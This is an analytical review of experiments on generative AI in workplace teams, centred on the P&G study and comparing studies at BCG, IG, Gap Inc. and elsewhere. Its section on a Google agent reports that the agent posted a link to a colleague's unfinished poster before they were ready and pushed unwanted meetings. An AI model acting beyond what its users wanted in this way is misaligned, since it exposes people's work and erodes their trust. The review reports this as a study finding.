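The researchers write that other employees working alone without AI "performed relatively poorly", but this group scored only 0.019 SD below core-job employees in the same condition. The 95% interval for the core-job advantage runs from about −0.30 to 0.34 SD, so these results do not show that experience helped, though it may have helped somewhat. Evaluators from outside P&G may also have missed the strengths of an experienced developer's proposal.

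The gap was small to begin with, so AI had little to close. AI raised the scores of core-job employees by 0.433 SD and those of other employees by 0.324 SD, so the estimated gap grew slightly. The interval for the difference between these gains runs from about −0.31 to 0.53 SD, so the data do not show that AI helped either group more.

The researchers instead base their conclusion on the finding that employees outside the core job who worked alone with AI scored 0.315 SD, almost the same as the 0.319 SD of teams without AI that had at least one core-job member. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.27 to 0.27 SD. This repeats the study's main comparison, between individuals with AI and teams without it, in a smaller sample. It shows that AI replaced experience only if those teams did well because of experience.

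The researchers classified a team as core-job if at least one member was a core-job employee, so the "other" teams had no experienced member. The low score of 0.014 SD therefore describes pairs of inexperienced people. It doesn't measure how inexperienced people do with an experienced colleague, because those pairs were counted as core-job teams.

The sample sizes and standard errors imply that only about 55 of the 241 teams had no core-job member, including about 23 that worked without AI. Among teams without AI, those with a core-job member scored 0.305 SD higher than those without one. This is the table's strongest sign that experience helped, but the confidence interval, about −0.13 to 0.74 SD, includes zero. The researchers report in an endnote that teams with one core-job member were indistinguishable from teams with two.

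A safer reading is that AI helped both experienced and inexperienced people who worked alone. That is useful to a company, but it is not the same as giving inexperienced people the knowledge of experienced colleagues.

### Did people gain knowledge or borrow it?

A marketer who writes a technically detailed proposal with AI may have learned enough chemistry to write a similar one without help. The marketer may instead have relied on the assistant for the chemistry without learning it. The assistant may also mix technical and commercial points by default, whatever the user knows.

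The P&G experiment cannot separate these explanations because participants who used AI did not repeat the task without it, which a test of learning would have required.

Some evidence suggests that the balance between technical and commercial ideas came from the assistant's default style. Many participants kept most of its wording, and proposals made with AI resembled one another. The suggested prompt based on P&G's five "vectors of superiority" would also have pushed anyone towards a mixture of the two. The researchers could check this by having evaluators rate how technical GPT-4o's answers are when it works alone. If those answers also fell in the middle of the scale, and proposals with more AI text were closer to them, the balance probably came from the model.

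The researchers end the journal article by asking whether working across boundaries with AI builds knowledge or only gives people temporary access to it.

### What happened when consultants lost access to ChatGPT?

Wiles and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in March and April 2024. They gave consultants data science tasks outside their normal work and later asked them to answer technical questions without ChatGPT.

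Of the 986 consultants who signed up for the BCG trial, 573 began it and 487 completed both tasks. One group had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short training session on using it for technical problems. The control group had a session of similar length on using Google, the programming site Stack Overflow and other ordinary resources. Because both groups received training, the trial gives a cleaner estimate of what the tool itself adds than the P&G experiment does.

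Each consultant did two of three tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding:** write Python code to clean and combine two sets of customer data, then find the five customers with the highest average spending.
- **Statistics:** find mistakes in a proposed analysis, interpret charts and calculate probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past international football results to build a model of how predictable each match was.

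The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if it worked alone. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, give the results in percentage points below the data scientists' benchmark:

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 below | 14 below | 49 |
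| Statistics | 32 below | 12 below | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 below | 26 below | 17 |

ChatGPT users were also about 9 minutes faster on coding and 14 minutes faster on prediction. Some knowledge of the field still helped. With ChatGPT, people who already knew how to code came within about 5 points of the data scientists on coding and statistics, but they stayed 20 points behind on prediction.

More people in the ChatGPT group submitted the coding task, which could have distorted the comparison. Wiles and colleagues recalculated the coding gain under the most and least favourable assumptions about the people who did not submit, and it stayed between 47 and 56 points.

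The earlier version says that consultants with ChatGPT did "just as well" as the data scientists on coding. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 30 points below the benchmark to 2 points above it, so the consultants could have done much worse. The current version no longer treats the two groups as equal.

After the tasks, both groups answered five questions without ChatGPT. The figures below show the share of the control group that answered correctly and the difference for people who had used ChatGPT:

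| Question | Control group correct | Difference for ChatGPT users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering rows in Python | 35% | 0.1 points | −8 to 8 |
| Chance of three heads in three coin tosses | 91% | 2.5 points | −3 to 8 |
| Whether scaling affects distance-based algorithms | 73% | 4.9 points | 0 to 10 |
| Handling missing data | 80% | −0.4 points | −11 to 10 |
| Identifying a type of prediction problem | 78% | −7.5 points | −15 to 0 |

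The differences average almost exactly zero. On the Python question, the one closest to the coding task, people who had just done far better with ChatGPT were no more likely to know the answer. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes a person stronger only while they wear it.

The test was short, and one question was too easy to reveal much learning. The control group also received training and practised the same tasks, so both groups may have learned something. The trial shows no extra learning from ChatGPT after a few hours of work, but the researchers note that people normally need repetition to acquire a skill, and the trial cannot show what months of use would do.

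ChatGPT users also became worse at judging the tool's limits. The researchers asked both groups how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. On the four it could not solve, such as choosing the best move in noughts and crosses, ChatGPT users were 5 to 10 points more confident that it would succeed. This overconfidence is a particular risk for people working outside their field, who are less able to spot a wrong answer.

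BCG announced the results more enthusiastically, answering "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether generative AI could help workers expand their capabilities. The paper's current title calls the upskilling "temporary". Six of the eight authors worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment.

### How far outside their own field can people work with AI?

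The benefit seems to depend on how much people already know about the neighbouring field. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested this at a large UK firm. They asked three groups of employees to plan and then write an article, and randomly chose which employees could use the company's AI tool.

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) identifies the firm as IG, a financial technology company. Its web analysts write such articles regularly, its marketing specialists do related work, and its technology specialists (data scientists and software developers) do neither. Without AI, the web analysts wrote the best plans. With AI, the three groups' plans were statistically indistinguishable. For the articles themselves, AI brought the marketing specialists up to the analysts' level, but the technology specialists still fell short.

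Interviews suggested that the technology specialists had made the AI's drafts worse by cutting passages and calls to action that made the articles effective as marketing, because they preferred short, direct text. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" A person who keeps more of the AI's text may therefore do better than one who edits it without understanding the field.

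The experiment had only 78 workers, according to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, a Harvard Business School article reposted in SUFE's university newsletter. If the three groups were equal in size and half of each had AI, each comparison had about 13 people per side. Differences smaller than roughly 0.8 standard deviations would usually not be statistically significant, so the finding that AI closed the gap in planning is less certain than the finding that a gap remained in writing.

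P&G's task was closer to the planning stage at IG. Participants described a product and the work it would require, but did not have to develop the formula or run the campaign. R&D and commercial staff also worked in the same business units and knew the company's standard questions about new products, so they may have been close enough for AI to bridge the gap between them. The IG results suggest that the gap could reappear when a marketer has to do the technical work, or a chemist the commercial work.

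Knowledge is also only part of what separates departments. According to an article about the IG research reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, marketing, sales and product teams have different budgets and power structures as well as different expertise. A chemist who writes a marketing plan with a chatbot's help will still need the marketing department to fund it.

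## Did AI provide the social side of teamwork?

Participants with AI were in a better mood after the task than individuals without it, but the researchers did not measure trust, support or belonging. The mood results therefore cannot show that AI supplied the social side of teamwork. In some studies of groups with an AI member, by contrast, people felt less connected to each other.

### How did the researchers measure mood?

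Participants rated six feelings on a scale of 1 to 7 at the start of the task and again after it. The researchers combined enthusiasm, energy and excitement into a score for positive emotions, and anxiety, frustration and distress into a score for negative ones. They then calculated how much each score changed between the two surveys, so someone who was equally cheerful both times scored zero.

As with quality, effects are measured relative to the control group's average, so a positive effect could mean only that people lost less enthusiasm than the control group did, not necessarily that they felt better at the end than at the start.

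The working-paper version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* contains a hint that people without AI lost enthusiasm during the task while people with AI held steady. In one table, among people whose expectations about using AI stayed the same, positive emotions changed by about −1.0 without AI and 0.0 with it. The paper does not state the units, so this reading assumes they are points on the original scale.

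For teams, the researchers averaged the two members' scores, which can hide a difference between them. Only one member operated the assistant. If that person enjoyed the task and the other felt like a spectator, the team's average could still look good.

### Did AI improve people's mood?

The table compares each condition with individuals without AI. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

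| Emotions | Condition | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Effect with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Team without AI | +0.269 | 0.03 to 0.51 | +0.257 (not significant) |
| Positive | Individual with AI | +0.457 | 0.25 to 0.67 | +0.485 |
| Positive | Team with AI | +0.635 | 0.38 to 0.89 | +0.666 |
| Negative | Team without AI | −0.136 | −0.38 to 0.11 | −0.006 (not significant) |
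| Negative | Individual with AI | −0.233 | −0.46 to −0.004 | −0.263 |
| Negative | Team with AI | −0.235 | −0.47 to −0.004 | −0.157 (not significant) |

The evidence that AI increased positive emotions is fairly strong. Both effects are large compared with their margins of error, and they grow slightly when the researchers add their controls. AI also helped people who already had a colleague, as teams with AI scored 0.37 SD higher than teams without it (interval about 0.10 to 0.64).

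The evidence that AI reduced negative emotions is much weaker. The intervals for individuals with AI and teams with AI only just exclude zero, and the effect for teams is no longer significant once the researchers add controls. Averaging AI's effects on individuals and teams gives a reduction of about 0.17 SD, with an interval from 0.33 to almost exactly zero.

The researchers write that individuals with AI reported positive emotions that "match or exceed" those of people in teams without it. Individuals with AI scored 0.19 SD higher, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.41. They were therefore unlikely to have felt much worse than people working with a colleague, but the experiment does not establish that they felt better.

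AI could match a colleague's effect on emotions without replacing the colleague. If it had replaced a colleague, it should have helped individuals more than teams, as the researchers argued for quality, but there is little sign of that here. AI raised positive emotions by 0.46 SD for individuals and 0.37 SD for teams, so the teams' gain was about 80% as large. The difference of 0.09 SD has an interval from about −0.25 to 0.43. AI and a colleague may have improved people's mood in separate ways.

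### Is a better mood the same as social connection?

A marketer might feel energetic because the assistant produced a good draft in two minutes. That would raise their score for positive emotions, but it would not mean they had company or someone to turn to when a project goes wrong.

There are several explanations for the better mood that have nothing to do with companionship:

- **Less work.** People with AI finished sooner and did not have to start from a blank page. Any tool that removes tedious work might have the same effect.
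- **Novelty.** Before the experiment, participants rated their use of ChatGPT at work at about 2.7 out of 5 on average. Many were probably still fairly new to such tools, and the excitement of trying one may not last beyond a single day.
- **Disappointment without AI.** Participants had signed up to learn about generative AI. Those who first had to work without it may have enjoyed the task less for that reason, which would make AI look better by comparison.

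The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* partly answers the last point. It explains that participants took the first mood survey after being assigned to conditions, so any disappointment they already felt would have lowered their starting score and not counted as a change during the task. However, participants did not know that other conditions existed. Some may have realised only during the task that they would not be using AI yet, and their disappointment would then appear in the results.

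The researchers also write that emotions did not differ significantly between conditions before the task, and cite their table of participants' characteristics. That table lists gender, seniority, experience and use of AI, but not emotions, so readers cannot use it to check the claim.

In the paper's abstract, the researchers credit the better mood to AI's "language-based interface". To test that, the experiment would have needed another group using a tool that did similar work without conversation, such as a form that returned a finished draft. If that group's mood improved just as much, the conversation would not be the reason.

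### Is less frustration always good?

The researchers warn that their results reflect "immediate reactions" rather than the relationships that develop in a team over time. They add that some disagreement helps creative work because it pushes people to explore an idea more deeply. A team that feels less tension may therefore produce worse ideas in the long run. This fits the finding that teams without AI seemed best at choosing among their own ideas, although that finding is also uncertain.

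"The Cybernetic Teammate" goes too far when it describes the drop in negative emotions as a "reduction of interpersonal friction". The survey asked about anxiety, frustration and distress, but not what caused them. AI reduced these feelings by 0.233 SD among people working alone, who had no colleague to disagree with. Without AI, teams reported no more negative emotions than individuals did, so there is no sign that working with a colleague caused much friction.

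The researchers also found that people whose mood improved more during the task were more likely to raise their expectations of using AI in future. They suggest that a good first experience could encourage people to keep using AI. But the same pattern appeared, more weakly, among people who had not yet used AI in the experiment. Each extra point of expected use went with a rise of 0.68 in the score for positive emotions among people with AI, compared with 0.30 among people without it. Some people may give more favourable answers to every question when they are in a good mood. The survey measured how much people expected to use AI, not whether they preferred it to a colleague, so it does not show that people wanted to work with others less.

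### How does a private assistant differ from an AI in the group?

An AI can affect relationships between colleagues in different ways depending on who reads its messages and what prompts it to write:

| Setting | Who reads its messages | What prompts it to write |
|---|---|---|
| Individual with AI at P&G | The user | The user's prompt |
| Team with AI at P&G | Both colleagues, on a shared screen | A prompt from the person sharing the screen |
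| AI member of a group chat | Everyone in the chat | A message from someone, or the AI's own rules for when to join in |

A private assistant can reduce contact between colleagues, because someone who gets an answer from it has less reason to ask a colleague, but it cannot interrupt two people who are talking. An AI that writes in a group conversation takes up part of that conversation. People have to read its messages and decide whether to answer, and they may reply to the AI instead of each other.

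P&G's teams with AI shared an assistant that did not speak on their video call and wrote only when prompted. These teams reported the largest improvement in positive emotions, so sharing an assistant does not seem to have spoiled working together. The transcripts of the teams' conversations could show whether colleagues talked to each other less when they had AI.

### What happens when an AI joins a group?

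Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, examined this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a July 2026 paper. Groups of undergraduates had 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send a rescue team to a climber stranded in a storm. Midway, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI member. The AI used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had the persona of a fellow student.

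According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI was the most talkative member of all 16 groups it joined, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The researchers used software to measure how closely each message related to earlier ones, and surveyed the students afterwards:

| Measure | Students in groups with AI | Students in all-human groups |
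|---|---|---|
| How much students responded to teammates' messages | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| How much teammates responded to students' messages | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The first two scores were about a third lower in groups with AI. Students in those groups also felt that people shared influence less equally. The difference in belonging was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

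In groups with an AI member, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation (correlation −0.52). With only 16 groups, the 95% interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the link could be strong or almost absent. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so the correlation may not be causal. The AI may have talked more in groups where students had little to contribute.

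Another weakness of the design is that groups with AI had two students and the others had three, so students with AI had fewer people to respond to and hear from. SmarterArticles notes that each student also contributed less in groups with AI, although one might expect people in a smaller group to say more. That makes group size a less likely explanation, but pairs of students without AI would have been a better comparison. P&G's experiment compared two-person teams with and without AI, but it measured mood instead of conversation.

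Graffius (2026), a consultant who sells advice on teamwork, argues in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the results apply to one talkative, uninformative AI and not to AI teammates in general. Graffius also points out that the students were new to each other, had no assigned roles and worked on a single moral dilemma. These are fair criticisms. The P&G assistant gave long answers to specific requests, so its users had a very different experience from the students.

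*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), another experiment with students, compared groups without AI to groups with either a supportive or a contrarian AI teammate and found no significant difference in how many messages students sent. The median student sent 10 messages without AI, 12 with the supportive AI and 11 with the contrarian one. Participation was about equally balanced in all three conditions. This suggests that an AI teammate does not necessarily make people participate less. It does not directly contradict the results from Irvine, because students can send as many messages as before and still pay less attention to each other.

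Other experiments also report effects on relationships. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, all-human teams reported more mutual learning and fuller consideration of everyone's ideas than teams with an AI collaborator. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) found in two randomised experiments that exposure to AI changed how people interacted with each other, including their shared language and social cohesion. These studies make it plausible that an AI member affects relationships between the people in a group, though most of the evidence comes from students who worked together briefly.

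### Do people get used to an AI teammate?

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, suggests that first impressions can be misleading. It followed 48 students in 17 teams over five weeks. Each team had a weekly text chat of about ten minutes with the same AI teammate, which decided when to join in. The researchers limited it to roughly 30% of the messages so that it would not crowd out the students.

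The researchers randomly gave each team one of two versions of an AI agent. The "Cognitive Agent" questioned ideas when a team agreed too quickly. The "Supportive Agent" invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions, but could not propose solutions.

Students rated the Supportive Agent as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet students in teams with the Supportive Agent came to think their team worked together better, starting below the other teams on this measure and ending above them (p = 0.015). They also came to use more positive words when they recorded their thoughts after each session.

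The AI may have gradually helped quieter students take part. Students may also have bonded over their irritation with the AI, since the teams that found it least helpful improved the most. The study could not separate these explanations. It also had no teams without AI, so it cannot show whether either version was better for relationships than no AI. It covers only four of the sessions, because one session had a technical fault and another used a much longer task.

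The students expressed less agreement and used fewer social words and exclamation marks when replying to the AI than when replying to teammates. They rated the AI as more helpful in sessions where it said more, whereas the students in the climbing exercise felt less valued when the AI dominated. A tool can seem useful to each person while making them feel less like part of a group, so a company that surveys its staff should ask about both.

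The main lesson for the P&G results is that the timing of a survey matters. Students' opinions of the AI and of their team moved in different directions over five weeks, which a survey on the first day would have missed. P&G's participants answered their survey on a single day.

### How do colleagues react to an AI at work?

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind studied an AI agent in the everyday work of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The agent could read team chats and shared documents, schedule meetings, file bug reports and message people without being asked. Over five months, it wrote more than 11,000 of roughly 41,000 messages.

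Reactions to the agent varied widely. One person called it a "lifesaver", while others found that it made extra work. Some teams gave it a name and felt more comfortable because it was friendly. Others disliked its jokes, praise and emojis. One participant said, "I don't want it to be excited for me or praise me." An average effect on mood across all participants would hide these opposite reactions to its friendliness.

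The agent also interfered with how colleagues dealt with each other:

- **It mistook discussion for conflict.** When colleagues were comparing points of view in a chat, the agent suggested that they meet to resolve their disagreement. Someone then had to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them had wanted.
- **It shared unfinished work.** One person told the team that a poster was going well, and the agent posted a link to it before they were ready to show anyone.
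- **It made some conversations less open.** Participants did not trust the agent to keep sensitive information to itself, so they moved discussions about hiring to places it could not see.

It sometimes also helped. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a separate thread.

A private assistant would avoid most of these problems because the user decides what to pass on to colleagues, but it would miss much of what the team is doing. The developers prevented the agent from using one-on-one conversations in group chats, and some participants found this made it less useful. One compared it with a good project manager, who can act on what they learn in private without revealing it.

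Another participant said they did not see the agent as a teammate because "it can't reject you, it's entirely a veneer." Praise from a colleague means something partly because the colleague could have withheld it. An assistant that encourages everyone may still make a day's work more pleasant, as it perhaps did at P&G, without making people feel that someone values their contribution.

These accounts come from interviews with 17 people in 11 teams. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of it, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. Some of the paper's authors built the agent, but they did not conduct the interviews or see the raw answers.

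## Do other experiments on AI in teams agree?

Other experiments have generally also found that AI improves written work, and the largest one also found that a person with AI can do about as well as a pair of people. The evidence that one person with AI can match a larger team is weaker. AI made teams worse at a game that needed close coordination, and at a large retailer, a fixed procedure for using AI seems to have made pairs' work worse.

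### Does one person with AI match a pair of people?

The most precise evidence comes from an experiment on advertising. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) compared people who made online ads with a human partner to people who made them with an AI partner. In October 2024, they recruited 2,234 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each pair had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report, with prizes for both quantity and quality.

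The AI partner used GPT-4o. It received the current state of the shared workspace, and every ten seconds the platform prompted it to send a message, edit the text, choose an image, generate a new one or wait. It could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad. Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was human, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner correctly identified it as AI.

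A separate group of 1,168 people then rated the ads. The table compares people with AI to human pairs, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Difference for people with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per person | 1.9 more (50%) | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Ads per team | 1.8 fewer (24%) | 1.2 to 2.5 fewer |
| Quality of text (1 to 7) | +0.32 | 0.28 to 0.37 |
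| Quality of image (1 to 7) | −0.14 | −0.18 to −0.09 |
| Likelihood of clicking (1 to 7) | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |

A human pair made about 7.6 ads and a person with AI made about 5.8. The last row is the closest to an overall rating, and its interval excludes any difference larger than 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. This is much better evidence of equal quality than the P&G experiment's 270 proposals from individuals with AI and teams without it.

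In early 2025, Ju and Aral also ran nearly 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. Ads made by people working with AI had a click rate about 1% lower than ads made by human pairs, with an uncertainty interval from 6% lower to 4% higher. Each click also cost 12 cents more, on an average of $7.53. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

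Ads with better text attracted more clicks, about 3.5% more for each extra point in the rating. Ju and Aral conclude that working with AI raised the click rate by about 1% through better text, even though the overall difference was close to zero. This is less certain than the overall result because they did not randomly assign text quality, so well-written ads may also have attracted clicks for other reasons.

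The 50% gain in ads per person is also hard to interpret, because nobody worked alone without AI. Human pairs shared one workspace, and both members had to confirm each ad, whereas a person with AI could submit one alone. Someone working alone without AI might therefore also have made more than the 3.9 ads per person that human pairs made. The human pairs also had some AI help, since they could generate images with Dall-E 3.

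Some summaries give larger numbers. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, reports that human-AI teams produced 60% to 73% more ads. Those figures come from earlier versions of the ad study. The October 2026 version reports a gain of 50% per person, not per team.

Matching a human pair's performance was probably easier in this experiment than at P&G, which deliberately paired people from two professions. The partners here were strangers from a general pool of participants, so neither had a specialism the other lacked.

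### Did the way people worked with the AI matter?

People delegated more to an AI partner than to a human one. The AI did 58% of the text work, while human partners average 50% by definition. People who delegated more produced better text, but their ads were less varied and their images were not clearly better.

Ju and Aral also write that, in human-AI teams, task-oriented communication "produced higher productivity". Their coefficients do not support this, because they imply that a person who sent the AI only task-related messages would make about 0.5 more ads than one who sent none, with an interval from roughly −1.3 to 2.3. The link with better text is clearer, at 0.33 points (interval about 0.09 to 0.57). But participants chose how to write to the AI, so people who were better at the task may simply have written in a more businesslike way. Ju and Aral acknowledge in their limitations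 section that these analyses are correlational.

The evidence on the AI's manner is firmer because the researchers assigned that manner at random. They prompted each AI to show high or low levels of five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), a second paper on the same 1,258 people with AI partners, examines how each trait in the AI combined with each trait in the person.

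The worst combination was an extraverted person with a conscientious AI, which lowered ad quality by 0.39 SD, about as much as individuals at P&G gained from using AI. In the three worst combinations, the AI questioned its partner slightly less and followed instructions slightly more. Ju and Aral suggest that this compliance may have hurt the ads, a concern similar to the P&G researchers' concern about flattery.

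Because the largest estimates were picked out of 25 combinations, they probably overstate the true effects, even though the researchers corrected their significance tests. Still, the comparison with human pairs averages across all the AI partners, including some with unhelpful personalities, so a single well-chosen personality might have done better.

### Do larger teams still have an advantage?

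*AI and jobs* also summarises Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong's *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024). They randomly assigned 435 professionals and students to 122 teams of three to five people. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT account with GPT-4, and in others every member had an account. A second experiment gave the same work to 139 individuals with ChatGPT.

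Everyone wrote a series of articles about job hunting for students and planned a digital strategy for a traditional retail chain. Six online raters scored each piece of work from 1 to 10.

| Group | Average overall quality |
|---|---|
| Individuals with AI | 5.22 |
| Teams without AI | 5.59 |
| Teams sharing one AI | 5.99 |
| Teams with one AI per person | 5.97 |

AI improved the teams' work by about 0.42 points after adjusting for the teams' characteristics (p < 0.01). That is roughly 0.4 SD, judging by how much of the variation in scores it explains. The P&G estimate for teams was smaller, but its wide interval reaches about the same value, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. Li and colleagues counted each team's two tasks as separate observations, so their result is somewhat less certain than it looks if teams that did well on one task also tended to do well on the other.

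Giving every member an AI did not raise the average score compared with sharing one AI. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.30 to 0.17 points, so the extra accounts added much less than the first one, though they may have added a little. Teams with several AIs produced more very good work and more very bad work. The extra accounts seemed to help more in larger teams and in teams whose members knew each other well or scored higher on an IQ test, but most of these results were only borderline significant.

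The researchers recommend having one or two "AI specialists" in a team, because teams did better when a few members wrote most of the text in the prompts. The evidence is thin. The pattern did not appear when they counted exchanges with the AI instead of the length of prompts, and they did not randomly choose who used the AI most. A team with one very capable member may do well and also leave the prompting to that person.

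In the result most relevant to the P&G comparison, individuals with AI scored 0.38 points below teams without it (p < 0.05). The abstract's claim that individuals with AI "matched the performance of conventional teams" is true only after the researchers adjust for time. Individuals finished much sooner, and among people who spent similar amounts of time, the gap fell to 0.15 points and was no longer significant.

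This adjustment does not show that individuals would have matched the teams if they had worked longer, because people who chose to keep going may have been more motivated or more careful than those who stopped early. To find out, the researchers would have had to assign working times at random.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The individuals took part in a separate experiment, and a similar panel of raters scored their work, so stricter ratings could account for some of the gap. The teams they were compared with also had three to five members, about 3.6 on average, while P&G's teams had two, so one person with AI had to make up for more missing teammates than at P&G.

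*AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, makes the shortfall look far larger. It states that individuals with AI scored "38 to 44% lower" than human-only teams. The original coefficients are 0.38 to 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, and these individuals scored about 7% lower on overall quality. The review also states that AI improved teams' work by 2 to 4 percentage points, but those numbers are the share of variation in scores that AI explains.

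### Does it help to tell people how to use AI?

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* reports a field experiment by Microsoft researchers with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, so the experiment measured the effect of different instructions for using AI, not the effect of AI itself.

The first task was for pairs. In 30 minutes, each pair wrote a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half of the 194 pairs worked however they liked. The other half followed a three-step protocol called "Create-Out-Loud":

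1. Meet on a video call.
2. Talk through the plan, so that the software produces a transcript.
3. Ask Copilot to write the first draft from the transcript.

Pairs with the protocol scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, about 5 points lower than the 15.6 for pairs without it (95% interval 3.2 to 6.7). Of the 97 pairs with the protocol, 71 produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 without it.

The size of this effect is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher scores, and pairs without the protocol wrote more (740 words compared with 454). Adjusting for length reduces the gap to 3.3 points. All the pairs with the protocol also worked in the afternoon, while the others worked in the morning. The researchers argue that tiredness could not explain a gap of about 0.8 SD, because studies of time of day usually find effects of 0.2 to 0.3 SD. But the two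 sessions may have differed in other ways.

Technical trouble was part of the reason. Of the 62 pairs with the protocol that reported how they had worked, 23 could not get onto a call together. Even the 22 pairs that followed the protocol as intended scored only 12.5, compared with 17.2 for the pairs without it that answered the same questions. The protocol may have taken time people needed for writing, and it made Copilot rely on a conversation that left out much of what they knew.

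Talking first might also have offered more at P&G. The Gap Inc. researchers mostly matched people from the same part of the company, so these conversations brought together less varied knowledge than one between a chemist and a marketer would.

In the second task, people worked individually to write a response to concerns about AI from the company's stakeholders. Those who had followed the protocol received training that described Copilot as a "thought partner", compared it to a smart intern, and had them practise going back and forth with it. The others learned about Copilot's features and how to write basic prompts.

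Average scores were 18.1 out of 20 with the "thought partner" training and 17.3 without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.22). Because so many documents received full marks, the researchers decided after seeing the results to also compare the share of perfect scores, which was 77% with the training and 62% without it (p = 0.02).

The apparent benefit also depends on leaving out the people who submitted nothing. More than half of the group with the training did not hand in a document, compared with 37% of the other group. Overall, 67 of the 194 people with the training produced a perfect document (35%), as did 76 of the 194 without it (39%). The missing documents may be due to frustration with the earlier protocol rather than the training, but the experiment cannot separate the two. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the training helped.

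Most of P&G's participants ignored the suggested prompts. The Gap Inc. results suggest that a strict procedure might have produced less favourable results there.

### When has AI made teams worse?

The clearest case is *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), a laboratory experiment that predates the P&G study and used a different kind of AI. Teams played a cooperative Nintendo Switch game in which they had one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe. In some teams, the researchers replaced a human player with the game's own automated player, which was better at the game than most people.

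The teams nevertheless did worse. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people had more trouble anticipating each other's movements and bumped into teammates more often. They also trusted the team less and put in less effort. The harm was greatest at first and in teams with low or medium skill, while highly skilled teams did not suffer.

An earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI* explains that some teams received a new human player instead. This comparison matters because any change in membership can disrupt a team that has learned to play together.

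Replacing a player with a better one can lower a team's results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team succeeds only if two players each do their part and coordinate. Two people who each do their part 80% of the time and coordinate 90% of the time succeed in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58%, of rounds. If an automated player replaces one of them and does its part 95% of the time, but coordination falls to 70%, the team succeeds in 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 53%, of rounds.

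More recently, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams that tried to reproduce published social science results. AI-assisted teams did no better than human-only teams. In the working-paper version, human-only teams also found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted teams. The success rate of AI-led teams was 57 percentage points below that of human-only teams.

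### Has anyone repeated the P&G experiment?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the P&G experiment. A replication would need all four conditions, with professionals from different functions working on real problems for their company. The closest studies each lack at least one condition:

- Ju and Aral had people with AI and human pairs, but nobody working alone without AI and no human pairs with an AI partner.
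- Li and colleagues had teams with and without AI, but no individuals without AI, and they tested individuals with AI separately.
- The Gap Inc. experiment had nobody without AI.

None of these designs can show whether AI helps individuals more than it helps teams. That difference is the basis for the P&G researchers' claim that AI partly replaces a colleague, so the claim still depends on one imprecise estimate.

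Newer experiments test different things. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), for example, varies when three-person teams may use AI during a creative task. In one condition, every AI response includes a reminder that the output is only a starting point for discussion with teammates.

### Why do the results differ?

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation can be tested by comparing them. Four differences seem most important.

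An AI can give advice on request, as the P&G assistant did, or act as a member of the team. Bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. The automated player in the Super Mario experiment acted by itself, so every teammate had to predict its next move, and nobody could ask it to change its plan. Ju and Aral's AI partner also acted independently, editing ads without waiting for a request, but the results were as good as those of human pairs. It worked with only one person, who could talk to it and had the final decision on every ad.

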